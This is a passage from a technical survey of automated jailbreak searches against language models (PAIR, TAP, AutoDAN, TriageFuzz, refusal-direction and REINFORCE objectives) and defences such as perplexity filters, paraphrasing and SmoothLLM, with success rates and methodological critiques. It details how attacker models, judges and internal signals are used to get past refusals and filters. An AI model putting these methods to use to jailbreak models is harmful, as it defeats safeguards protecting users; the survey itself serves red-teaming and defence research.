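That study did not revise any question based on the reply it received. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) added this step in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, with a method called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model receives a harmful request and writes a prompt. The target responds, and a judge scores the response to decide whether it is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, response and score, and writes a new prompt. The attacker model sees all its previous attempts, but the target sees only the current prompt because each one starts a new conversation.

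The target's response gives the attacker model much more information than the score does. If the bakery chatbot declines to give its lemon cake recipe and explains that the recipe belongs to the company, the attacker model can take this reason into account in its next attempt. A score of 1 out of 10 would show only that the last attempt had failed. In the 2024 version of the paper, the judge answers only yes or no, and the loop stops at the first yes. Every score the attacker model receives is therefore a no, and all its guidance comes from the responses and its own written assessment of its progress. Nasr and colleagues found a yes-or-no score nearly useless in their evolutionary search, but PAIR can work with one because its attacker model reads the responses.

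Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate conversations for each request, with at most three prompts in each, so the limit was 90 queries per request. The attacker model was Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and the judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The average query counts they report cover only the requests that succeeded. The last column of the table adds the 90 queries used on each failed request and divides the total by the number of successes.

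| Target | Success rate | Queries per success, as reported | Queries per success, with failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,924 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | none |

The "twenty queries" in the title applies to the easier targets. The low average reported for Claude Instant, 13.7 queries, covers only the three requests that succeeded, and the other 97 used up their whole budget. PAIR still needs far fewer queries than GCG, which used about 256,000 evaluations per request and succeeded on 56% of the requests with Vicuna and 2% with Llama 2. The comparison is slightly unfair to GCG because its figure is for a full run, while PAIR stops at its first success, but counting differently would not close the gap.

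It is less clear how much PAIR's rewriting contributes. Chao and colleagues found that a conversation was most likely to succeed at its first or second prompt, with diminishing returns after that. In conversations of more than 50 prompts, performance fell because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. The first prompt in a conversation uses no feedback, so a good part of PAIR's success may come from starting 30 separate conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating a plain request could rival published jailbreaks. A run with 90 first prompts and no rewriting would be a natural control.

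Small differences between versions of PAIR also need some caution. In one test, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 87% when the attacker model no longer had to assess its own progress. But the standard version had scored 88% in the main experiment with the same attacker model and target, so the six-point drop is barely larger than the five-point difference between two runs of the standard version.

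### Branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) came two months after PAIR and turned its chain of rewrites into a tree. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes several variants of each prompt. An evaluator model discards unpromising variants, mainly those off the topic of the original request, before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes it as a beam search, the technique HotFlip had used on single letters. In that description, the relevance check is yes-or-no, and a score of 10, the maximum, counts as success.

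Suppose the attacker model writes three variants of each prompt, two prompts survive each round, and the search lasts three rounds.

| Round | Variants written | Removed by the relevance check | Sent to the target | Scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2, 4 | 2 and 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 10 (success) |

The search sends 11 queries to the target. Without the relevance check it would send 3 + 6 + 6 = 15. If it also kept every prompt instead of the best two, it would send 3 + 9 + 27 = 39, and each further round would send three times as many queries as the one before.

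To save the four queries, the evaluator has to check all 15 variants. This is worthwhile if the target is expensive to query or its owner is watching for abuse. The check also protects the search from misleading scores. Suppose one variant asks the bakery chatbot how people usually make lemon cake. The chatbot answers in full, and the judge mistakenly gives the answer a 7. Without the check, that variant would take one of the two surviving places, and the search would go on to refine an off-topic question.

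Mehrotra and colleagues report that TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 37.7. On the later GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% and PAIR on 78%, and TAP used 60% fewer queries. The researchers measured success both by using GPT-4 as a judge and by reading the outputs themselves. PAIR's 60% on GPT-4 is higher than the 48% in its own paper, which used different requests and a different judge.

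"Tree of Attacks" tests TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with parts of the method removed. Limiting it to one variant per prompt cut the success rate from 84% to 48%. Removing pruning kept the success rate within 12 points of the full method's but nearly doubled the number of queries. The drop to 48% probably overstates the value of branching, because writing one variant at a time also means fewer attempts in the same number of rounds.

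*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison by a separate team, found almost no difference between TAP and PAIR. It tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 questions, allowing up to 50 prompt modifications per question and using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. TAP succeeded 65% of the time on average and PAIR 64%, though on GPT-4 PAIR was ahead, 80% to 71%. The limit on modifications puts TAP at a disadvantage because the variants it discards also count towards the limit.

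Both averages are less impressive given that the same questions succeeded 42% of the time with no jailbreak. The benchmark includes topics such as political campaigning and impersonation, on which the models mostly answered the plain questions. On illegal activities, plain questions succeeded only 3% of the time, while the 17 attacks averaged 42%.

### Evolution and fuzzing

PAIR and TAP have a model compose a prompt for a harmful request, while other methods derive new prompts from jailbreaks that people have already written. AutoDAN, published by Liu and colleagues in 2023, uses a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters a set of prompts and uses the best ones to produce the next generation. GPTFuzzer, from the same year, adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it altered inputs until it fails. It picks a seed prompt, has a language model change it, tries the result on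 the target, and adds successful variants to the pool of seeds.

AutoDAN, which people often group with PAIR because its prompts are readable, chooses the survivors of each generation by the same kind of loss as GCG. An attacker can't compute this loss from the target's text alone, so Chu and colleagues list AutoDAN as an attack that needs more than black-box access, and tested it only on their five open models. It succeeded 70% of the time on those models, where TAP averaged 57% and PAIR and GPTFuzzer each averaged 53%. The finer signal from the loss may explain some of AutoDAN's lead, but AutoDAN also had the advantage of starting from prompts that had worked before.

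Those seeds make the prompts easier to filter. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, reduced AutoDAN's average success rate from 70% to zero and GPTFuzzer's from 58% to 1%. PAIR's fell only from 64% to 56%, and TAP's from 65% to 59%. Chu and colleagues attribute the larger drops to the similarity of prompts derived from a fixed set of seeds. A filter that measures how improbable the wording is had no effect on AutoDAN or GPTFuzzer, so their prompts passed as normal language even though Prompt Guard recognised them easily.

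### Telling the attacker what was missing

A single score can't distinguish a refusal from a willing but empty answer. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, therefore give the attacker model a diagnosis. Their judge, a model called Jev, estimates the probability that the response tries to fulfil the request. It also rates how specific the response is, how complete, and how relevant to the original request. The search ranks attempts by

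m = P(engages) · S,

where P(engages) is the probability that the response attempts the request and S is its specificity, between 0 and 1. The bakery chatbot's cheerful advice to mix good lemons with care might have an engagement probability of 0.95 but a specificity of 0.1, for a score of about 0.1. A hesitant reply that gives half of the real quantities might have values of 0.6 and 0.7, for a score of 0.42. If an attempt improves, the attacker model works on whichever is weaker, specificity or completeness. If it doesn't, the search changes its approach or eventually restarts from the best attempt so far.

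Tan and colleagues allowed only ten queries per request and used Mixtral as the attacker model for every method. Their targets were five open models with seven to nine billion parameters and three small commercial ones. They scored the final results with two judges that were not used in the search. The table gives success rates from one of these judges, the HarmBench classifier, on 100 requests from the benchmark of Zou and colleagues. AutoDAN-Turbo is a later method that builds a library of strategies, and despite its name it needs only black-box access.

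| Target | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | Diagnostic feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, average | 58.8% | 72.6% | 59.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 67% | 44% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 62% | 22% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 15% | 4% | 19% |

The new method had the highest success rate on every target, but it led TAP by only four requests out of 100 on two of the commercial models. With a budget of 40 queries on Claude Haiku 5.5, its success rate rose to 31% and TAP's to 25%. Attacks on the open models succeeded after far fewer queries. Quadrupling the budget added only 2.4 points to the new method's average on those models, so most of its successes came within the first ten queries.

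The comparison doesn't show that the diagnosis caused the improvement, because the new method also differs from PAIR and TAP in its judge, its rules for changing approach and its restarts. Isolating the diagnosis's effect would require running the same search but giving the attacker model only the single number m, without the other ratings. The small query budget also favours the new method, which was designed for it. PAIR was designed to use 90 queries across 30 conversations, so ten queries cover only a fraction of those conversations.

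### Changing only the words that matter

In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) tried to use fewer queries by making better changes to the prompt. Most rewriting methods treat every part of a prompt as equally worth changing, but Chen and colleagues found that refusals depend mostly on a few words. They also found that the prompts likely to be refused are largely the same across models. When they ranked prompts by each model's internal tendency to refuse, the correlation between two models' rankings often approached 0.9.

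TriageFuzz uses an open model to estimate which parts of a prompt contribute most to the target's refusal, and an attacker model then rewrites those parts. The open model also predicts which failed attempts came closest to succeeding, and the method generates more of the next round's variants from those. The attacker needs only black-box access to the target, but must have the open model's weights and a computer that can run it.

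They tested six open models and three commercial ones on requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with a classifier called MD-Judge deciding success. The results on the commercial models, in per cent, were:

| Target | Queries allowed | PAIR | TAP | GPTFuzzer | TriageFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 68.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 94.0 |
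| GPT-4o | 10 | 38.5 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 61.5 | 52.0 | 5.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 28.0 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 80.5 |

The gap is widest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where TriageFuzz did better with ten queries than any rival with 25. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence about the commercial models of 2026. On Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, TriageFuzz needed 18 queries per request to reach a 90% success rate, while the best rival needed 62.

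This study has better evidence than the one on diagnostic feedback about what caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues also ran a version that differed only in changing randomly chosen parts of the prompt, and its success rate rose more slowly on the three models they tried. Replacing the open model with one from a different developer changed the results by only a few points, which fits their claim that models tend to refuse the same things.

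### Ordinary prompt optimisers

Developers already use programs that improve prompts automatically by trying out instructions, measuring how well a model performs a task with them, and keeping the better ones. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three such optimisers from DSPy, an open toolkit, and replaced the usual measure of quality with a danger score between 0 and 1, which GPT-5.1 assigned to each response. They left the harmful requests unchanged and optimised the system prompt over 150 of them. Like the shared GCG suffix, the result is one text meant to work for many requests.

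The table gives mean danger scores before optimisation and with SIMBA, the optimiser that did best on all four models.

| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.347 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.774 |

SIMBA ran for at most four steps, but the study doesn't set a fixed number of target queries, so SIMBA's efficiency can't be compared with PAIR's. Because the figures are mean scores, Claude's 0.347 doesn't show how many of its answers were fully dangerous. The attacker also has to control the system prompt, which a developer building on a model can do but an ordinary user of a finished chatbot can't. Even with these limits, the result suggests that tools not designed for attacks can pose a risk, because a developer who used one to optimise a system prompt purely for answering more questions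 might weaken a model's refusals without meaning to.

### What plain language gains and loses

Readable prompts get past filters that flag improbable text. When Chao and colleagues added such a filter to Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 81%, while GCG's fell from 56% to 3%. Readability doesn't always protect a prompt, since the same filter cut PAIR's rate on GPT-3.5 from 51% to 17%.

Readable prompts also seem to transfer to other models more often, although not to well-defended ones. Of the PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini Pro, compared with 4% of GCG's suffixes on each. On GPT-3.5, GCG did slightly better, with 57% to PAIR's 52%. Almost no prompts from either method worked on Llama 2 or the Claude models. Chao and colleagues suggest that meaningful prompts exploit weaknesses that models share because they are trained on similar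 data.

Rewriting a prompt can change the request itself. An attacker model, unlike GCG, can get an answer by asking for something milder, as with the question about how people usually make lemon cake. The risk grows with each rewrite. If each rewrite had a 10% chance of losing something essential, and nothing restored it, about 27% of the prompts would be missing something essential after three rewrites.

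TAP checks the prompt for drift from the original request, while Tan and colleagues use a relevance rating to check the response. Their judge also has a separate category for responses that answer a harmless reading of the request. But these checks are themselves judgements by a model. Drift is a particular problem for TriageFuzz, because the words that trigger a refusal are often the words that make the request harmful. The method is designed to soften those words while preserving the request's intent. But MD-Judge checks for violations of a safety policy, and a response can violate a policy without giving what the original request asked for. Shamsi and colleagues avoid this kind of drift because their optimisers never change the request.

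These methods also depend heavily on the attacker model. In PAIR's tests on Vicuna, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of the requests and the much larger GPT-3.5 on only 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its own safety training and because it was harder to make it follow the required output format. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with Vicuna in attacks on the small open model Qwen 2.5, TAP's success rate dropped from 76% to 32%, which put it behind PAIR, whose rate dropped from 57% to 37%. The rate for diagnostic feedback dropped from 86% to 78%. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, which also used Vicuna, PAIR beat TAP on all three commercial models, while the open models were evenly split. A low success rate may therefore reflect a poor attacker model, and one study's ranking of methods may not hold in another.

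Changing the judge can also change the measured gap between methods. On the five open models, TAP led PAIR by 14 points with HarmBench as the judge. Tan and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, which rates how useful a response is for the harmful request. With that judge, the two methods were almost level, at 0.725 and 0.716.

When a judge scores prompts during the search, its errors also affect what the search does next. A missed jailbreak makes the search continue after it has already found a working prompt. A false alarm ends the search with a useless prompt, which is counted as a success if the same judge reports the results. Chao and colleagues compared judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses. Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless responses, while GPT-4 missed 7% and wrongly flagged 16%. They chose Llama Guard because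 it raised few false alarms, accepting that it would miss many jailbreaks.

Scoring the final results with a separate judge partly remedies this. *TASO* (2025), which optimises a template and a suffix in turn, uses a separate judge to avoid overfitting to the one in its loop. Shamsi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 both to guide the optimisers and to score the final results, and checked a sample of 25 scores by hand. Some of the increase they reported could therefore come from responses that suit GPT-5.1's scoring. Audits of judges have since examined this problem more closely.

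The judge that guides a search can also be used to defend against it. Tan and colleagues used Jev to filter the responses of Qwen 2.5, and the success rate of their own attack fell from 86% to 1%. That drop is not very surprising, because the attack had selected responses that Jev scored highly. But the filter also reduced the success rates of PAIR to 3% and TAP to 4%, although neither had used Jev. Tan and colleagues applied the filter only after each search had finished, so an attacker who could observe the blocks and adapt to them might do better.

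## Probabilities, activations and whole-response rewards, 2024 to 2025

PAIR and TAP use the target's text, while GCG uses the gradient of a loss. A search can also use signals between these two, such as the probability of a single word, a measurement taken inside the model before it answers, or a judge's average score over several complete responses. With these signals, the attacker does not have to wait for rare successes, but each signal measures something slightly different from harmful compliance.

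### The price of a yes-or-no signal

Suppose an attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Prompt A succeeds on 0.1% of attempts and prompt B on 0.2%, so B is twice as good, but the attacker can discover this only by counting rare events. A standard formula gives the number of queries per prompt needed to tell two success rates p₁ and p₂ apart:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

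The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, in a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For A and B, n is about 23,500 queries per prompt, and the attacker would expect about 24 successes from A and 47 from B. Comparing 100 prompts this carefully would take 2.35 million queries.

Most of these queries are needed because successes are so rare. If the success rates were 10% and 20%, B would still be twice as good, but about 200 queries per prompt would be enough. A yes-or-no signal therefore requires the most queries at the start of a search, when the target refuses almost everything.

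A search can work with less certainty, because one wrong choice doesn't necessarily ruin it. With 1,000 queries per prompt, A would average one success and B two. B would be ahead about 61% of the time and A 18%, with ties the rest of the time. That is better than guessing, but the comparison is still unreliable and takes 2,000 queries.

### Searching by token probabilities

An attacker who can see token probabilities needs only one query per prompt to find that the model is twice as likely to start its reply with an agreeing word after prompt B as after prompt A.

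Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used random search in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024). Their method changes part of the prompt at random, reads the probability that the model will begin its reply by agreeing, and keeps the change if that probability has risen. It computes no gradients, so it doesn't need the model's weights.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) credits the 2024 paper with getting past leading models in the Llama, Claude and GPT families. This result doesn't show how much the probabilities contributed, because the 2024 paper used a set of attacks adapted to the models. Geisler and colleagues point out that the attacks also relied on prompt templates and restarts, among other additions.

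Park and colleagues later ran this attack on a small Llama 2 model and found a much lower success rate. It succeeded only 2% of the time under the default conditions for which the search had optimised its prompts, so access to probabilities evidently doesn't guarantee success.

The probability of an opening is also a weak guide to the rest of the answer. Suppose that after prompt A, the target begins with the agreeing word 0.1% of the time, and 80% of those answers are harmful. After prompt B, it begins that way 0.2% of the time, but only 10% of those answers are harmful. Counting only answers that begin this way, A produces harm 0.08% of the time and B 0.02%. An attacker who compared the prompts by the probability of the opening would choose B, although A is four times as likely to succeed. The provider can also withhold the probabilities.

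### A direction associated with refusal

An attacker who has the model's weights can inspect its internal state before it writes anything. As the model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many suspect that particular directions in that space correspond to particular concepts.

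Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that mediates refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result points from the model's typical state on a harmless request towards its typical state on a harmful one.

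A difference between averages could be a side effect that has no influence on the answer, so Arditi and colleagues tested this direction by intervening on the models. A model refused far fewer harmful requests when they prevented it from representing the direction, and it refused even harmless requests when they added the direction as it read them. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous.

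The direction can serve as a compliance signal because an attacker can measure how far a prompt pushes the model along it. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, and v is the activation at the last token of the prompt, the measurement is

s = r · v,

which means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, r was (0.6, 0.8), and harmless requests had an average s of 1. A prompt with activation (3, 4) has s = 5, while one with activation (4, 1) has s = 3.2. The target might refuse both, but the second prompt has moved it closer to its usual state on a harmless request. One forward pass over the prompt gives this number, and the target doesn't have to write a word.

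There is some evidence that successful jailbreaks lower this signal. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions that a small Qwen model normally refused and appended one GCG-style suffix that worked on the model. For comparison, they also tested the instructions alone and with random suffixes of the same length. Activations lined up closely with the refusal direction in both comparisons, but with the working suffix they looked much like activations for harmless requests.

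The researchers also examined the eight attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from, that contributed most to the refusal direction. With the working suffix in place, these heads gave less weight to the harmful instruction and more to the suffix. This analysis covers one suffix on one model, so it may not explain jailbreaks in general. Eddoubi and colleagues found that tokens placed before a request could succeed while most layers still gave more attention to the request, which suggests the explanation has limits.

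Park and colleagues tested three attacks on seven open models and found that a prompt's position along a refusal-related direction strongly predicted whether the jailbreak worked. The position also varied with the system prompt, which may help explain why a new system prompt could change the success rate so much. But a signal that predicts the outcome of existing prompts may become less reliable once a search optimises it, because the search may find prompts that change the signal without changing the model's answer.

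Derya and Sunar tried such a search by giving a GCG-style attack a loss that rewards both low similarity to the refusal direction and evasion of a particular detector. The resulting prompts had a pattern of similarities across layers that neither ordinary harmful prompts nor harmless ones showed. Low similarity to the refusal direction therefore didn't mean that the model was in the same state as on a harmless request. A new detector built on this pattern had an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

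### More than one direction

Later studies dispute that refusal depends on a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two of them. One of these, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025), found cones of directions, any of which could control refusal. If so, an attacker could lower the signal along one direction and the model could still refuse because of another.

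Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it. This could explain why Arditi and colleagues found that their suffix suppressed the refusal direction, while a 2023 study they cite found that suffixes hardly changed the model's representation of harmfulness. The two studies may have measured different things. An attacker who tracked harmfulness during a search might therefore see no progress on a prompt that was about to work.

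*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, or too vague. Each kind had its own direction in the models' activations, though the safety-related directions were more alike. But pushing models along these different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much. The researchers explain this by proposing that all refusals share a core set of internal features, while other features give each kind its style.

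On this evidence, a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal but may still be a useful way to measure it. It can't measure the quality of the answer, so Arditi and colleagues scored refusal and harm separately. They searched each response for typical refusal phrases and used a safety classifier to check for harmful content.

### Optimising the expected score

Geisler and colleagues tried to optimise what the attacker actually wants, the expected judge score H(x). The obstacle is that the target draws whole tokens and a separate judge then scores the finished text, so there is no smooth path from the score back to the prompt. REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method from 1992, gets round this by rewriting the gradient as

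∇H(x) = Σ P(y | x) · J(b, y) · ∇log P(y | x), summed over all possible responses y.

∇ is the gradient with respect to the prompt's tokens. The judge only has to supply a number, J(b, y), and the attacker computes the last factor from the target's weights. Since every term is weighted by the probability of the response, the attacker can estimate the sum by sampling a few responses. Reinforcement learning normally uses such a formula to change a model's weights, but this attack uses it to change the prompt and keeps the weights fixed.

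An estimate from a few samples is noisy, so Geisler and colleagues compare each response with the others. With K responses, the weight of response i is

wᵢ = J(b, yᵢ) − the average score of the other K − 1 responses,

and the search follows the sum of wᵢ · ∇log P(yᵢ | x). If three responses score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75, −0.3 and −0.45. The search tries to make the first response more likely and the other two less likely. If all three were refusals with a score of 0, every weight would be 0 and the search would have no direction to follow. The method therefore adds a small constant to the comparison, which makes the search move away from all the responses when they are all harmless.

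That helps only a little, because moving away from refusals doesn't give the search a specific target. The judge's score could in principle provide a finer guide, but nearly all scores were close to 0 or 1. The score compares the judge's probability of answering "yes, this is harmful" with that of its most likely other answer, so probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 give a score of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third. Geisler and colleagues also scored shortened versions of each response to catch answers that started harmfully, but the judge often gave these a zero.

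Their main remedy was to choose most of the responses instead of sampling them all. Each step uses up to four: the familiar agreeing sentence, the target's most likely response, one random response, and the most promising harmful response found so far. In one run on Llama 3, a random response was harmful at step 7, and the search began optimising towards it. By step 17 the target's most likely response was also harmful. The agreeing sentence then became less likely again, because the search had found a different way to make the model comply.

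In tests on Llama 3 8B that left out some of these responses, GCG succeeded on 35% of requests with the agreeing sentence alone, and adding a random response made almost no difference. Adding the remembered harmful response raised the rate to 56%, and adding the most likely response raised it to 73%.

### What the new objective gained

The main experiment used 200 requests from HarmBench and five small open models. Geisler and colleagues used the new objective in both GCG and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). Like GBDA, PGD optimises mixtures of tokens, and it converts them to whole tokens as it goes. The table gives success rates in per cent, labelling the agreeing sentence "fixed" and the REINFORCE objective "expected".

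| Target | GCG, fixed | GCG, expected | PGD, fixed | PGD, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

The new objective did better in every comparison, but with PGD on Llama 2 it gained only five points. So a better objective can't make up for a search that performs poorly for other reasons.

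On Llama 3, much of the original problem seems to have been a badly chosen fixed sentence. AdvPrefix, a method from 2024, picks openings suited to the target model. With one of these openings, ordinary GCG succeeded on 70% of requests, close to the 73% for the new objective with the standard sentence. Combining the new objective with an AdvPrefix opening gave 81%.

The two approaches differed more on a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The standard sentence gave a 2% success rate and the AdvPrefix opening gave 14%. With the new objective, these rates rose to 23% and 48%. The paper's abstract gives 50%, but 23% is the fairer comparison with 2%, because the 50% figure covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the unprotected model, and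 those searches started from the unprotected model's harmful answers.

Some of the gain may come from overfitting to the judge. For GCG, the HarmBench judge both guided the search and counted the successes. For PGD, a different judge guided the search, so the two judges' counts can be compared. On the smaller Gemma model, the search's own judge counted 96% of requests as successes under the new objective, while the HarmBench judge counted 70% from responses of the same length. Under the fixed sentence, which didn't use a judge in the loss, the figures were 66% and 58%. The gap between the judges grew from 8 points to 26, which suggests that the search partly exploited quirks of its own judge. But the HarmBench judge's success rate also rose by 12 points, even though the search hadn't optimised for it, so some of the improvement was real.

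*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human ratings of outputs from several attacks, including this one. On this attack's outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. The human raters also didn't find the responses clearly more harmful as the searches went on. However, they saw only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, so optimisation could still have produced more flagged responses without making each one more harmful.

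### Cost against noise

On a high-end GPU, a step of ordinary GCG on Llama 3 took about 1.3 seconds. A step with the new objective took 2.6 seconds when the responses were short and harmless, and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Over 500 steps, GCG would take about 11 minutes and the new objective between 22 minutes and almost two hours. Even when Geisler and colleagues ran ordinary GCG for ten times as many steps, the new objective did better on Llama 3 for most amounts of computing time.

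Most of the extra time in the slow case goes into comparing candidate edits. The search reuses the same responses and scores for every candidate and checks how likely each candidate makes those responses, because generating new ones each time would take far longer. It leaves out the random response at this stage so that one lucky draw doesn't decide the choice.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost of one reading | Random noise | What it can get wrong |
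|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | Black-box | One full response and a verdict | Very high while successes are rare | The judge's errors |
| Probability of an opening | Grey-box | The start of one response | Almost none | Ignores the rest of the answer |
| Refusal direction | White-box | One pass over the prompt | Almost none | Ignores what the answer contains |
| Expected judge score | White-box for the REINFORCE gradient | Several responses and their scores | High with few samples | The judge's errors, and bias from chosen responses |

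The estimate in the last row is noisy. If a prompt has a 10% chance of producing a harmful response, the average of four independent yes-or-no scores has a standard error of √(0.1 · 0.9 / 4) = 0.15, which is larger than the rate. Halving the error takes sixteen responses. Choosing three of the four responses reduces the noise, but the estimate no longer reflects what the target would usually write. Geisler and colleagues accept this bias because purely random sampling would rarely find a harmful response early on.

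Geisler and colleagues also tested whether the signal matters more for proposing edits or for choosing among them. On Llama 3, when the new objective was used to choose, random edits did worse than edits proposed by a gradient but still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Gradients from the old fixed sentence also worked well for proposing edits, as long as the final choice used the new objective. Geisler and colleagues think this is because GCG tests 512 candidates at each step, so a rough shortlist is good enough. They expect that the new objective could also improve gradient-free searches, including the one by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

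## Defences and adaptive tests, 2023 to 2026

A jailbreak search can fail for several reasons: its prompts don't reach the target intact, its scores are misleading, the target keeps refusing, a filter blocks the answer, or the attacker runs out of attempts. Defenders have tried to cause each of these failures. Most defences also affect ordinary users, who may get slower or worse answers or have harmless requests blocked. A defence that stops every known attack may still fail an adaptive test, in which the attacker adjusts the attack to that defence.

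### Filtering and altering prompts

GCG's suffixes are gibberish, so a simple defence is to block text that a language model finds very improbable. The usual measure is perplexity. If a text has n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)), where the sum runs over the n tokens.

A text's perplexity rises as its tokens become less probable, and it is 1,000 when each token has a probability of 0.001. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

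The perplexity filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* blocked nearly every GCG prompt on five open models. When the researchers modified GCG to seek natural wording too, it struggled to produce prompts that were both natural and effective. But the filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked the text in short stretches. The researchers thought this was too many to reject and suggested checking suspicious prompts further instead.

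The same study tested using ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the target model. A paraphrase keeps the request but usually loses the suffix. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no suffix. On Alpaca, a model with almost no safety training, it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca complied with 95% of the requests even without a suffix. Paraphrasing can therefore help only when the model would refuse the request without the suffix. It also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10% to 15%.

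Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing 10% of a GCG suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2. Their defence makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and collects the target's answers. A judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the user receives one of the answers from the majority group.

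Let α be the probability that an altered copy fails to jailbreak the target. The defence succeeds if at least half the copies fail, which has the probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With five copies, the vote blocks the attack 94% of the time if α = 0.8, but only 16% of the time if α = 0.3, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting therefore helps only if the attack already fails on most altered copies.

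Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that a suffix stops working exactly when at least k of its characters have changed. This gives a mathematical guarantee, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, say the assumption rarely holds. Their version allows some chance that the attack still works after those changes, and they estimate that chance from data on real attacks. The original assumption suits a brittle suffix better than a readable prompt, which keeps its meaning after a few typing errors. Even so, SmoothLLM roughly halved the success rate of PAIR's readable prompts on Vicuna and GPT-4.

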